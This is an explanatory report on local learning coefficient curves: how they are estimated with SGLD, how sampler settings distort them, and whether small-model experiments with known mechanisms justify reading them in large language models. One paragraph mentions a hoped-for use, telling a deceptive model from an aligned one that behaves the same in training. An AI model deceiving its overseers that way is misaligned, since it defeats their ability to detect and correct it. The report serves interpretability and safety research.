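# Do successful tests in small, reverse-engineered networks justify reading learning-coefficient curves in large language models?

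## What a learning-coefficient curve is and what it is taken to show

The local learning coefficient (LLC) measures how tightly training data pin down a neural network's parameters near a trained solution. It comes from singular learning theory, a branch of mathematical statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed for models in which many parameter settings compute the same function. Researchers estimate the LLC at intervals during training and plot it against training step. In small networks whose inner workings they already know by other means, the curve often changes around the time a new mechanism forms. Some researchers hope to interpret the same curves in large language models, where nobody knows the mechanisms. How well the small-network results support this depends a great deal on what the reader wants to conclude from a curve.

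### Loss, parameters and checkpoints

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers called parameters. A toy network may have a few hundred, while Pythia-6.9B, a language model from an openly released family, has 6.9 billion. Training adjusts the parameters to lower the loss, which measures how badly the network predicts its data. A language model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the text before it, and its loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the actual next token. The loss would be about 0.69 if the model always gave the right token a probability of one half, and zero if it always gave the right token a probability of one.

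The loss can be pictured as a landscape, where each point on the ground is one complete setting of the parameters and the height of the ground is the loss. Training moves downhill, and a checkpoint is a copy of the parameters saved at one step along the way. The familiar loss curve shows only the height at each checkpoint. The LLC describes the shape of the ground around a checkpoint, which can differ greatly between two networks with the same loss.

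### The volume law

Suppose training has reached a local minimum, the bottom of some valley. Pick a small tolerance ε and ask how much of the nearby parameter space has a loss within ε of the bottom. Call that volume V(ε). It shrinks as the tolerance shrinks, and the LLC is the rate at which it does so. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, defined it as the exponent λ in

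V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ as ε goes to zero,

where c is a constant. The full law carries an extra factor, a power of log(1/ε), which matters only in some cases.

With two parameters, u and v, the loss u² + v² forms a round bowl. The points with loss below ε form a disc of radius √ε and area πε. The area is proportional to ε¹, so the LLC is 1.

Now let the loss be (u + v)², so that the data constrain only the sum of the two parameters. Raising u and lowering v by the same amount leaves the loss unchanged, so the valley has a flat floor along the line u = −v. The points with loss below ε form a strip along that floor, with a width proportional to √ε. Within any fixed neighbourhood, the strip's length stays the same as ε shrinks, so its area scales as ε^(1/2) and the LLC is 1/2.

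A single parameter with loss u⁴ gives a flatter valley. The loss stays below ε when u lies between −ε^(1/4) and ε^(1/4), an interval of length 2ε^(1/4), and the LLC is 1/4. Dividing ε by 10,000 divides the disc's area by 10,000, the strip's area by 100, and the interval's length by only 10.

The round-bowl result extends to any number of parameters. If a model has d parameters, the data determine all of them, and the loss rises quadratically in every direction, then V(ε) scales as ε^(d/2) and the LLC is d/2. Classical statistics assumes this case. For Pythia-6.9B it would mean an LLC of 3.45 billion. Neural networks have LLCs below d/2 because of degeneracy, which means that their parameters can move in some directions with little or no change in loss. *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety* (Hoogland, 2025) gives the example of a dead neuron, whose output is zero on every input. The network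 multiplies that output by a weight, and the result is zero whatever the weight is, so the weight contributes nothing to the LLC. In this case, the geometry of the loss reflects a fact about the network's internal structure, namely that it does not use this neuron. People who hope to read mechanisms from LLC curves are generalising from cases like this one.

That hope calls for caution, because the LLC does not measure how much a constraint matters to the output. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) gives a small example in which a model's output depends on one parameter θ through the product sθ, where s is a fixed scale. The parameter is trained to the value 1 with a loss of ½s²(θ − 1)². The LLC is 1/2 for every positive s, yet setting θ to zero raises the loss by s²/2, which can be arbitrarily small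 or large. The LLC reflects only that a constraint exists and how the loss rises along it, for example as a square or a fourth power.

### From one number to a curve

Nobody can measure V(ε) directly in a network with millions of parameters. Researchers instead estimate the LLC by sampling, usually with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which is gradient descent with added noise. The sampler moves among parameter settings near the checkpoint, and the average rise in loss over those settings, suitably scaled, is the LLC estimate. This estimate may differ from the true LLC. To make an LLC curve, researchers repeat the procedure at many checkpoints of one training run and plot the results in order.

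The estimates depend on the sampler's settings, so the settings must stay the same along the curve. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, hold them fixed across all checkpoints of a given model, on the stated hypothesis that any distortion the settings introduce does not spoil comparisons between training steps. The shape of a curve is therefore more trustworthy than its height. The definition also assumes that the network is at a minimum of the loss, but a checkpoint in the middle of training is usually not at one, and the sampler may find parameters nearby with lower loss. Ji and colleagues show with a one-parameter example that the estimate can then be negative, which a true LLC cannot be.

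Researchers can also narrow the measurement by using a refined LLC, which lets only one component's parameters move, computes the loss on only one kind of data, such as computer code, or does both. A curve for a single component is more informative about mechanisms than a curve for the whole model, since it at least shows where in the network the geometry changed.

An early set of curves shows why people found the LLC attractive. Lau and colleagues trained ResNet18, an image classifier, on a standard set of small photographs, varying the optimiser's learning rate, batch size and momentum. Most of the training losses fell to zero, so the loss curves ended up looking alike, but the LLC curves still differed. Runs with higher learning rates, smaller batches or more momentum ended with lower LLC estimates and did better on test images. The experiment did not involve identifying any mechanism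 inside the classifier, and it does not show whether a bend in one of those curves corresponds to anything in particular.

### Circuits, ablation and ground truth

Most language models today are transformers. A transformer is a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which carry information from one position in the text to another, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each position separately. This literature usually treats each head and each MLP as a component. Pythia-1B has 16 layers, each with eight heads and one MLP, for a total of 144 components.

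A circuit is a set of components, each with its own role, that together carry out an identifiable computation. The best-known circuit continues repeated sequences. If a text contains A B C and later A B again, C is a good guess for the next token. In many transformers, an "induction head" predicts C by attending to the earlier occurrence and copying what came next. It relies on a head in an earlier layer that attends to the previous token. "Mechanism" is a looser word for whatever internal computation produces a behaviour, whether or not anyone has identified its circuit.

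Researchers test a proposed circuit mainly by ablation. They replace a component's output with something uninformative, such as zero or its average over many inputs, and measure how much the model's predictions change. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, treats ablation as a test of necessity, meaning that if the behaviour disappears along with the component, the model needed that component. To test whether a component is sufficient, researchers run the model on an input that lacks the relevant information, patch in the component's output from a run that had it, and see whether the behaviour comes back.

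Ablation shows what a model needs at one checkpoint, and Barez and colleagues caution that removing an induction head from a finished model does not establish that the circuit's formation caused the ability to appear. Ablation can also miss redundant parts. Ji and colleagues give the example of a model that computes a + b − ab, with a and b both equal to 1. The output is 1, and it stays at 1 if either a or b is set to zero, but it falls to 0 if both are. Someone who ablated one part at a time would conclude that neither did anything. Refined LLCs taken one at a time miss the redundancy too. With b held at 1, a can move freely without changing the loss, so the refined LLC for a alone is zero, and likewise for b. The loss rises only when both move. It then has the form u²v², where u and v are the changes in a and b, and the LLC is 1/2, this time with the extra logarithmic factor.

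In this report, "ground truth" means knowledge of a network's mechanism obtained without using the LLC. This restriction avoids circular reasoning. If a researcher sees a bend in the curve, looks for a mechanism at that step and finds one, the match is weaker evidence than it looks because the bend guided the search.

Such knowledge is obtainable in small models because the experimenter sets the task and often knows in advance what a solution could look like. Barez and colleagues recount how researchers studied networks trained on modular arithmetic (addition on a clock face). The researchers recovered the algorithm, a set of trigonometric identities, from the finished network and then traced it back through earlier checkpoints. They found that it grew gradually over a long stretch in which the network still failed on unseen sums. Timaeus, a research organisation founded in 2023 to apply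 singular learning theory to AI safety, describes transformers that learn to do linear regression from examples in their input. The candidate solutions are two known statistical estimators, one that generalises and one that in effect memorises the training tasks, so an experimenter can check at every checkpoint which one the network's outputs resemble. The ground truth in these cases is usable but not certain, because reverse-engineering can go wrong and a network can match an estimator's outputs without using its method.

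Nobody chose the algorithms that a large pretrained language model uses or has a list of candidates for them. The model performs a vast number of computations on all kinds of text, and many of these share components. Ji and colleagues name the lack of an independently identified mechanism as one of the obstacles to testing LLC estimates at this scale. They also note that existing accounts of circuits are assembled by hand, for one task and one checkpoint at a time, and that the results depend on the kind of intervention. A curve for a whole training run therefore can't be checked against a known account of what the model learned, though with enough labour researchers can build a partial account for a single narrow skill.

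### Five claims a reader might draw from a curve

People who write about LLC curves mean different things by "reading" them. They make at least five claims, listed here roughly from weakest to strongest.

1. The estimate tracks some property of the loss surface.
2. The estimate tracks the model's complexity.
3. A change in the curve marks a mechanism forming.
4. A quiet curve means that nothing formed.
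5. The curve can warn of a dangerous capability.

Claim 1 is unlikely to be entirely false, since the procedure moves the parameters and records the loss. The more interesting question is which property the curve measures. Ji and colleagues point out that, near a trained solution, the estimate reduces to the Fisher information (a matrix recording how steeply the model's predictions change in each parameter direction) plus correction terms. If the corrections are small, an LLC curve may provide little information beyond an ordinary measure of curvature.

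Claim 2 has theoretical support. Lau and colleagues interpret the LLC, λ, as roughly the number of extra bits needed to specify the parameters when an already small error tolerance is halved. Urdshals and colleagues prove, under idealised conditions, that a sender and receiver who share a model can encode n data points with an overhead that grows like λ log n. Hoogland compares the coefficient to the length of the program that the network has learned. These interpretations concern the true LLC, and whether they also apply to estimates of it is a separate question. Greater complexity in this sense need not mean greater sophistication. According to Timaeus, the memorising solution in the linear-regression transformers becomes more complex as the number of training tasks grows, while the general method is the simpler one. A rising curve could therefore mean that a model is learning a clever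 algorithm or that it is memorising a long list.

Claim 3 moves from geometry to mechanism. Timaeus makes a version of it for small transformers, reporting that the LLC can reveal boundaries between stages of training even where the loss does not show them, and that these stages correspond to particular structures in the data. Barez and colleagues accept that changes in LLC curves coincide in time with identifiable developmental events, and call this the central empirical result of the research programme. Looser versions of the claim also circulate. For example, the episode description for *Embryology of AI*, an interview with two founders of Timaeus on the podcast *The Cognitive Revolution*, credits them with the ability to identify "critical phase changes" in models of up to 7 billion parameters. Many listeners will hear that phrase as claim 3.

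In the small-model tests, researchers already knew that a mechanism had formed and saw that the curve changed. With a large model, they must infer from a change in the curve that a mechanism has formed. That inference is safe only if few other things change the curve, and a change in the data mixture, the learning rate or the general scale of the weights might do so. Even when the inference is correct, it doesn't show which mechanism formed because, as Ji and colleagues point out, geometry alone isn't enough to identify the computation that a change reflects.

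Claim 4 does not follow from claim 3, because a measure that never gives a false alarm may still miss real changes. In the sθ example, the parameter's effect on the output can grow from negligible to enormous while the exponent stays at 1/2. A network that gains one constraint and loses another in the same interval would also show no net change. Barez and colleagues warn that most transitions are too small to appear in the slope of the loss curve, so a flat slope is no evidence that no transition occurred. Anyone who asserts claim 4 needs an argument that the LLC does not miss transitions in the same way.

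Claim 5 requires that the curve change early enough for someone to act, that the developer work out which ability is forming, and that the ability be dangerous. Barez and colleagues report that the evidence so far is largely retrospective. Researchers detect transitions and match them to known events after training has finished, and nobody has yet demonstrated that they can predict a transition before it happens. How much of claim 5 a developer needs depends on how they use the curve. If they run more tests when it bends suddenly, a false alarm does little harm, but if they skip tests because it is smooth, they are relying on claim 4.

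Hoogland's ambitions go further than any of the five. He hopes to let researchers infer a model's algorithms from the geometry of its loss, and so tell a deceptive model from an aligned one that behaves identically in training. This depends on the geometry reflecting the algorithms, which he presents as a hypothesis.

### How large a model anyone has measured

Timaeus has been more careful about scale than some people who describe its work. In its review of 2024, it says that its experiments validate singular learning theory as science, but that the small-model results do "not yet establish" whether the techniques will work on frontier models, which it puts at hundreds of billions of parameters. It also says there that it has scaled its key techniques to models with billions of parameters, "eliminating our main concerns around tractability."

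The two statements are compatible because tractability is an engineering question. Timaeus reports that standard methods for splitting a model across many chips keep memory use manageable, and that a few hundred samples often give consistent measurements even in large models. But consistent measurements can still be wrong, and an accurate measurement of geometry may still have no clear relation to mechanisms. In September 2025 Hoogland described the link between developmental transitions and learned structure as established for small language models, and said that the group had been looking at "larger and larger models" to show that the link continues to hold.

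The largest model with a published whole-model LLC curve appears to be Pythia-6.9B. Urdshals and colleagues plotted curves for Pythia models from 14 million parameters up to that size. A single estimate for Pythia-6.9B took about three and a half hours on one H200, a high-end data-centre chip. Ji and colleagues used 154 checkpoints for Pythia-1B. A curve with that many checkpoints for Pythia-6.9B would take one H200 about 22 days, which a company that trains frontier models could easily manage.

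Researchers have made related measurements in slightly larger models. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) measured susceptibilities in a 9-billion-parameter reward model, a network that scores other models' answers. Susceptibilities measure how a model's expected losses change when particular training examples are given more or less weight. They used these measurements to reduce the model's bias towards long and heavily formatted answers. The example weights they computed also helped a 27-billion-parameter model, but they did not repeat the measurement there. They are affiliated with Resolution, a research organisation that has since merged with Timaeus, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 445*.

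Leading developers mostly do not publish parameter counts, so it is uncertain how much larger frontier models are than Pythia-6.9B. By parameter count, the measure Timaeus uses, a model with 200 billion parameters would be 29 times the size of Pythia-6.9B, and one with a trillion would be 145 times its size. Frontier models also go through long further stages of training, where some of the capabilities that worry people most may form, while the Pythia curves follow base models, which are trained only to continue text.

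## What the estimator measures, in solved cases and in large models

The LLC curves for Pythia models come from essentially the same formula that Lau and colleagues tested on much simpler networks, for which mathematicians know the correct value. But the sampler's settings are very different in the two cases, and they affect what the number means.

### From the volume law to an average loss

Write w for a complete setting of the parameters and w* for the checkpoint. The LLC estimate, the scaled average rise in loss near the checkpoint, is

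λ̂ = nβ [E L(w) − L(w*)]

where L is the loss, E is an average over parameter settings near the checkpoint, and nβ is a positive number that the researcher chooses.

The average is a weighted one. Each setting w has a weight proportional to

exp(−nβ L(w) − (γ/2) ‖w − w*‖²)

The first term gives more weight to settings with low loss, and the second gives more weight to settings close to the checkpoint. Statisticians call this weighting a localized, tempered posterior. With n data points and β = 1, the first term is the one that Bayes' rule gives. Raising the inverse temperature β strengthens the effect of loss on the weighting, and raising the localization strength γ strengthens the effect of distance from the checkpoint.

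An average loss can reveal the volume exponent λ if w* is a minimum, γ has little effect, and the volume law V(ε) ∝ ε^λ holds near w*. The amount of parameter space with a loss of about ε above the minimum is then proportional to ε^(λ−1). Multiplying this by the weight exp(−nβε) gives a gamma distribution with mean λ/(nβ). This mean is the average rise in loss, so multiplying it by nβ recovers λ. A larger nβ keeps the draws at lower losses, but the multiplication cancels this exactly, so in the ideal case the choice of nβ does not affect the result.

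Lau and colleagues derived the formula differently, from Watanabe's result for β = 1/log n. Chen and Murfet (2025), in *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients*, note that the result also covers other constants divided by log n, and that researchers use other values because the sampler behaves better with them. Watanabe's result assumes a bounded region around the minimum, whereas γ only pulls samples softly toward it. Lau and colleagues conjecture that this soft pull leaves the coefficient unchanged under suitable conditions, but have not proved it.

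### The sampler and its settings

Nobody can compute the average exactly for a large network, so researchers approximate it with SGLD. The sampler starts at w* and repeatedly changes the parameters by

Δw = (η/2) [−nβ ∇L(w) + γ(w* − w)] + noise

where η is the step size and the noise is Gaussian with variance η in each coordinate. The gradient ∇L(w), which the sampler estimates from a small random batch of data, points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. The first term therefore pushes the parameters downhill, the second pulls them back towards the checkpoint like a spring, and the noise knocks them about. After enough steps, the sampler should visit parameter settings in proportion to their weights. Researchers usually discard an early stretch of the chain, called burn-in, and average the loss over the rest.

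Lau and colleagues found that step size was the most important setting. If it is too small, the sampler does not spread out fully, and the estimate is too low. If it is too large, numerical errors push the estimate up, sometimes until the computation overflows. A chain that is too short also gives a low estimate, and even a slow upward slope in the recorded losses can mean a serious underestimate. With a very large γ, the loss has little influence on the sampler. For difficult cases, they recommend a γ between 1 and 10, with smaller steps and longer chains.

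### Networks with exact answers

A deep linear network multiplies its input by a series of matrices, with no nonlinearity between them. It can only compute what a single matrix could, but infinitely many sets of factors multiply to give that same matrix, which makes the network's loss surface highly degenerate. In 2024 the mathematician Miki Aoyagi published an exact formula for the learning coefficient of these networks. This made them the most realistic models in which anyone could check the estimator against exact values.

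Lau and colleagues generated random deep linear networks ranging from about a thousand to 100 million parameters. They completed about 100 runs at each of the smaller sizes but only 54 at the largest, because computing time was limited and some chains diverged. The estimates followed the exact values closely across the whole range. They stayed accurate when the researchers started from a minimum found by ordinary training instead of from the true parameters.

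This comparison is inexact because Aoyagi's formula gives the lowest LLC among all the best solutions, and the solution under test might have a higher one. In *From Global to Local*, Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025) built a stricter benchmark in which they know the exact LLC at each point. They tested "special" points, the most degenerate solutions, in networks of up to about 100 million parameters. They tested "generic" points, which are less degenerate, only in networks of up to about 10,000 parameters, because the exact calculation requires too much computation beyond that.

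Plain SGLD was accurate at generic points but consistently underestimated the LLC at special ones. At the step sizes where its average error at special points was close to zero, a significant fraction of its chains diverged. RMSProp-preconditioned SGLD, a variant that adapts each parameter's step size to recent gradients, worked over a wider range of step sizes. It was also better at ranking pairs of networks by their true LLCs, which matters more than absolute accuracy when comparing checkpoints. However, it systematically overestimated the LLC at generic points.

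These results show that the procedure can recover a real geometric quantity in networks with 100 million parameters, but that its error depends on how degenerate the network is. If a network became more degenerate during training, its learning coefficient would fall, and plain SGLD could exaggerate the fall by shifting from accurate estimates to low ones, even with every setting held fixed.

Why the estimator succeeds is also an open theoretical problem. The usual proofs that SGLD converges require the gradient to grow at most linearly with distance. Hitchcock and Hoogland show that the loss of a deep linear network with N layers is a polynomial of degree 2N, so its gradient grows too fast whenever N is greater than 1. Mathematicians had already proved that a closely related sampler, which uses the whole dataset at each step, diverges in such cases. The estimator still works when the sampler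 stays near the checkpoint.

### Checks without an exact answer

No such formula exists for deep nonlinear networks. *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (Furman and Lau, 2024), an earlier report of the deep linear experiments, says that the estimator's accuracy for nonlinear networks "remains out of reach" until mathematicians derive theoretical values for them. Researchers have instead checked whether the estimates behave as an LLC should.

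Some of the checks concern the sampler, SGLD. In a small network with two hidden layers of 20 neurons, Lau and colleagues compared SGLD with a slower method that uses the full dataset and corrects numerical errors at each step. The two methods' estimates agreed for datasets of 100 to 100,000 examples. This suggests that SGLD's shortcuts introduced little error in that network, though the formula could introduce the same error into both estimates.

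Another check uses a symmetry of networks with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged. Dividing one layer's weights by a positive number and multiplying the next layer's by the same number does not change the function the network computes. The true LLC also stays the same, as it does under any smooth, reversible change of coordinates. The estimate stayed the same over eight orders of magnitude of rescaling, but the researchers achieved this by using the known rescaling factor to adjust the sampler by hand. Nobody knows the corresponding factors in a language model, so a practical sampler would have to learn the adjustment.

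The estimates are also repeatable. Lau and colleagues trained a 1.9-million-parameter classifier of handwritten digits 80 times with each of two training methods, and the estimates were all on the order of 1,000. They were lower for the method designed to find broad valleys, as the theory predicts. Ten training runs of a 3.3-million-parameter language model also gave similar estimates. This repeatability shows that the estimates aren't mostly random noise, but a systematic error would repeat too. Lau and colleagues say they cannot calibrate the estimates for ResNet18, the image classifier behind their early LLC curves, and that these estimates are useful only for comparison with one another.

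### What changes in a large model

Although nobody knows the exact LLC of a large transformer, there is a simple case in which one can work out what the estimator would return at any setting. Suppose the loss rises by ½μx² when the parameters move a distance x in some direction. The number μ is the curvature in that direction. The weighting on x is then a bell curve with variance 1/(nβμ + γ), so the average rise in loss is ½μ/(nβμ + γ). Multiplying by nβ and adding up the directions gives

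λ̂ = ½ Σ nβμ/(nβμ + γ)

Ji and colleagues give the same formula in slightly different notation. In this case, each direction with positive curvature adds ½ to the true LLC, however small the curvature, but its contribution to the estimate approaches ½ only when nβμ is much larger than γ.

For the Pythia models, Urdshals and colleagues set nβ to 30 and γ to 300. With these settings, three directions with curvatures of 1, 10 and 100 would contribute about 0.045, 0.25 and 0.455 to the estimate, for a total of 0.75, half the true LLC of 1.5. The estimate therefore depends on how steep the constrained directions are as well as how many there are.

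The deep linear checks used settings that nearly remove this dependence. The table compares the settings for the largest deep linear networks with those for the largest Pythia model. Its last row gives γ/(nβ), the curvature at which a direction contributes half its full amount.

| Setting | Deep linear networks, about 100 million parameters | Pythia-6.9B |
|---|---|---|
| nβ | about 72,000 | 30 |
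| γ | 1 | 300 |
| Step size | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Steps per chain | 50,000 | 100 |
| Half-contribution curvature | 0.000014 | 10 |

The thresholds differ by a factor of about 700,000, although curvatures in different networks are not directly comparable because they depend on the scale of the weights and the loss. The deep linear experiments tested the estimator under conditions where it comes close to counting constrained directions, but they do not show that it does so at the Pythia settings.

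When most curvatures are far below the threshold, the estimate is roughly proportional to their sum. If 1,000 directions each have a curvature of 0.1, the true LLC is 500, but the estimate at the Pythia settings is about 5. If every curvature then doubles, the true LLC stays at 500 and the estimate rises to nearly 10. An LLC curve could therefore double while the number of constrained directions stays the same.

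This may be useful to someone who wants to detect mechanisms. In the earlier example of a parameter that affects the output through a scale s, the true LLC is ½ however large s is. The curvature there is s², so at the Pythia settings the estimate rises from 0.045 when s is 1 to 0.455 when s is 10. The estimate can therefore increase when a constraint comes to matter more, even though the true LLC stays the same. But it is then more like an ordinary measure of curvature, and we can no longer use the theorems about the LLC to interpret it.

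The formula ignores the preconditioning that Urdshals and colleagues used, and it assumes that the sampler runs long enough to spread out fully. They ran four chains per estimate, each with 200 steps for models below a billion parameters and 100 steps for larger ones. In plain SGLD, 100 steps at the Pythia-6.9B settings would produce only about 9% of the full variance in a flat direction, while 200 steps at the Pythia-14M settings, which have a much larger step size, would produce essentially all of it. Preconditioning could change these figures a great deal, but they are a reason for caution when comparing the heights of curves between model sizes, since the samplers may have spread out more fully in some models than in others.

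Urdshals and colleagues acknowledge gaps in the theory of SGLD, whose convergence results require conditions such as long chains and shrinking step sizes. They also report that their estimates are sensitive to the inverse temperature, which should in principle cancel out. The quadratic formula shows one way this can happen. Doubling nβ to 60 while leaving γ at 300 raises the total for the three directions above from 0.75 to 0.89. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026), a study of networks that generalise long after they have memorised their training data, found a similar dependence on γ.

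The grokking study varied only the sampler settings on a single trained model, and the estimate changed log-linearly with γ at several step sizes. The study concluded that exact comparisons with theoretical values are difficult.

The third problem Urdshals and colleagues list is that their estimates look unrealistic, since they are only in the hundreds for models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. If each constrained direction contributed its full ½, an estimate of 300 would mean that the data constrain only 600 directions in a model with billions of parameters. It seems more likely that a great many directions each contribute a little.

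The size of the estimates also shows how much the sampler raises the loss. Dividing an estimate by nβ gives the average rise, so an estimate of 100 at nβ = 30 means a rise of about 3.3 per token. That typically cuts the probability of the correct token by a factor of 28. In the deep linear settings, an estimate of 100 would mean a rise of about 0.0014. The LLC describes how volume shrinks as the loss tolerance goes to zero, but most of the models sampled in the Pythia runs are badly damaged. This fits with Ji and colleagues' finding that standard settings move each weight by several times its own size.

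### Checkpoints that are not minima

All of this assumes a minimum, but at a mid-training checkpoint the loss usually still slopes downhill in some directions. Cai (2026), in *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes*, works out the extreme case of a loss with a slope and no curvature at all. The sampler drifts downhill until the pull of γ balances the slope, and the estimate is exactly

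λ̂ = −(nβ)² ‖g‖² / γ

where g is the gradient at the checkpoint. At the Pythia settings this is −3‖g‖².

A direction can also have both slope and curvature. At the Pythia settings, a direction with a curvature of 10 contributes 0.25 at a minimum. If the loss also has a slope of 1 in that direction, the contribution falls to about −0.88. A whole-model estimate can therefore be positive and still include a large negative part. As training converges and the slope shrinks, the LLC curve can rise even if the curvature never changes.

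To deal with this, Lau and colleagues suggest smaller steps, shorter chains or a larger γ, all of which risk exploring too little. In their ResNet18 experiments, they removed the rare negative and divergent estimates by hand. Furman and Lau tracked deep linear networks through training by replacing the correct answers in the data with the network's own current outputs, which makes every checkpoint an exact minimum. The estimates rose as the networks passed through known stages of increasing complexity. This is good evidence that the estimator can follow structural change, but researchers usually compute the curves for language models on the original data, which doesn't guarantee that each checkpoint is an exact minimum.

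Cai instead measures how much the loss varies among the draws, not how far its average lies above the checkpoint's loss, so the method needs no reference loss. In the ideal case, (nβ)² times the variance also equals λ. A slope still affects the result, but it now adds (nβ)²‖g‖²/γ instead of subtracting it. Random variation between batches of data also inflates the variance, though it averages out in the usual estimate. In five small digit classifiers, Cai's corrected measure fell and then rose during training, while the uncorrected variance kept falling over the later period. At one checkpoint, the correction removed 77.5% of the uncorrected value.

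### Comparing checkpoints under fixed settings

Urdshals and colleagues respond to these difficulties by hypothesizing that comparisons within one training run remain valid if the settings stay fixed. The quadratic formula gives this some support, because with nβ and γ fixed, the estimate always rises when a curvature rises. A higher value therefore means that the loss surface has become steeper or more constrained overall. They also find that the estimates track how well the models resist compression, which is separate evidence that the estimates are informative.

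The reply depends on the sampler's errors staying roughly constant along the curve. But in the deep linear benchmark the errors changed with degeneracy, and a step size that works at one checkpoint may be unstable at another. When Hitchcock and Hoogland estimated refined LLCs for attention heads in a four-layer language model, the preconditioned sampler gave consistent curves and plain SGLD did not. When the step size was too large, the preconditioned sampler failed obviously, whereas plain SGLD could return plausible but wrong numbers.

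The estimate also depends on the scale of the weights. Suppose training doubles a group of weights without changing the network's function, as can happen when a later operation normalises their output. The curvature in those directions falls to a quarter. At the Pythia settings, a direction whose curvature fell from 10 to 2.5 would contribute 0.1 to the estimate instead of 0.25, although the true LLC would not change. Preconditioning might correct for some of this, but fixed settings alone do not.

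For these reasons, a bend in a curve is better evidence if it persists when the step size, γ and nβ change, and if the gradient and the scale of the weights do not bend at the same point. These checks require a few more sampling runs at a handful of checkpoints, which is little work compared with finding a circuit.

### Temperature as a resolution dial

Chen and Murfet offer a more positive account of the dependence on temperature. They break down the distribution of text into patterns called modes and rank them by strength. A strong mode might reflect a very common combination of words, and a weak one a rare regularity. Dropping the weak modes leaves a simplified "effective" distribution. They prove that, under certain assumptions, LLC estimates are insensitive to modes below a threshold strength. On this account, the estimate describes the loss surface for the effective distribution, and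 raising the inverse temperature nβ lets the sampler resolve finer detail.

This would explain how estimates can be informative at checkpoints that are not minima. A model halfway through training may already have learned the strong patterns and so be close to a minimum for the simplified distribution, while its loss on real text is still falling. The main assumption is that the model's gradients and log-probabilities barely depend on the weak modes. Chen and Murfet give reasons to expect this, but it has to hold throughout the region the sampler visits, and the Pythia draws appear to lie far from the checkpoint. Their result is about the ideal average, so it does not correct errors from short chains or unstable steps.

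If the account is right, a mechanism that serves only a rare pattern in the training text could form without moving the whole-model estimate, because the pattern lies below the sampler's resolution. A flat curve would therefore offer little reassurance that no such mechanism had formed. A refined LLC computed on data rich in that pattern might reveal the mechanism, but the researcher would have to know which pattern to look for.

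## Experiments in small models whose mechanisms are known

In a small enough network, researchers can identify mechanisms without using the LLC, then check whether the LLC curve changes when those mechanisms form. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024) does this for two transformers, one trained on ordinary text and the other on a synthetic regression problem.

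### A language model with five stages

The language model has two layers of eight attention heads each, no MLPs, and 3,355,016 parameters. Earlier researchers had found induction heads in models of this kind. The team trained it for 50,000 steps on about 5 billion tokens at a constant learning rate, so changes in the learning rate cannot explain any bend in the curve.

They divided the training run into stages by a rule. They smoothed the LLC curve, calculated its slope against the logarithm of the training step, and placed a boundary wherever the slope was zero or close to it. The idea comes from Bayesian statistics. With n data points, the posterior favours the region of parameter space with the lowest value of

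F ≈ nL + λ log n

where L is the loss at the bottom of the region and λ is its LLC. A degenerate solution with a slightly worse loss can therefore win while data are scarce. Suppose one solution has a loss of 0.10 and an LLC of 5, and another has a loss of 0.09 and an LLC of 20. The second takes over once n passes about 14,000. If gradient descent behaves similarly, the LLC should climb from one plateau to the next as the network moves between solutions. Gradient descent isn't Bayesian inference, though, and the team uses this only as an analogy.

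The rule produced five stages, and the team then looked for changes in the model that coincided with them.

| Steps | LLC estimate | Change in the model | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–900 | Rises | Predicts each token from the one before | Predictions come within 0.3 of the lowest possible loss for this strategy |
| 900–6,500 | Rises | Uses token positions and learns common sequences of three or four tokens | Removing position information starts to hurt, and loss on common sequences falls relative to other text |
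| 6,500–8,500 | Falls | First-layer heads attend more to the previous token | Attention measured on random sequences |
| 8,500–17,000 | Rises | Induction heads form in the second layer | Attention measured on sequences with a repeated token, and better predictions late in a text |
| 17,000–50,000 | Nearly flat | No significant change found | |

The match with the induction circuit is the most convincing, because other researchers had described the circuit and devised ways to measure it before anyone drew this curve. But the circuit formed gradually. The second-layer heads began to use the output of the relevant first-layer heads before step 6,500, when neither the attention patterns nor the predictions had measurably changed. The previous-token heads then kept strengthening across two stages. The LLC also fell between steps 6,500 and 8,500, whereas the Bayesian analogy describes transitions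 in which it rises, and the team could not fully explain the fall.

The team ran the experiment five times, with different initial weights and data orders. The first four stages appeared in every run. In three runs, the rule split the last stage further, but the team considered the late estimates too noisy to interpret.

They also trained a one-layer model with 3,091,336 parameters, which is too shallow to build an induction circuit. Like the larger model, it came closest to pure previous-token prediction at step 900. However, its LLC estimate peaked around step 400 and then fell until step 900. The team did not closely investigate the drop, so the mechanism for this stage of the curve is unknown.

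### A transformer that learns regression from examples

The regression model has 51,717 parameters in two layers, each with four heads and an MLP. Each input contains up to eight example pairs (x, y), where x is a list of four numbers and y is a weighted sum of them plus noise. These weights change with every input, so the model has to infer them from the examples. Researchers can compare the model's outputs with those of the best possible predictor, which is known for this problem.

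In the first 1,000 steps the model learned to ignore the examples and predict values near zero, the best guess without them. Between steps 1,000 and 40,000 it learned to use the examples, and the LLC estimate rose. The estimate then fell until step 320,000, in two stages separated by a plateau at step 126,000. During the fall the model kept improving on typical inputs but got worse on unusually large ones. The team found no significant change in the remaining 180,000 steps.

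Many of the weights in the network's final normalisation layer shrank to zero, which plausibly explains part of the fall. Later weights that multiplied those signals stopped affecting the output, as with the dead neuron. The same reasoning applies when a matrix loses one of its independent directions. If the next matrix has 64 outputs, 64 of its parameters become irrelevant and the true LLC falls by 32. Strictly, the argument requires the weights to reach exactly zero. The team offers this explanation as a conjecture and says that it has not established a causal link.

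All five stages appeared in all five runs, with very little variation. The learning rate rose for the first half of training and then fell, but it peaked at step 250,000, which is not near any of the stage boundaries. The learning-rate schedule is therefore unlikely to have caused them.

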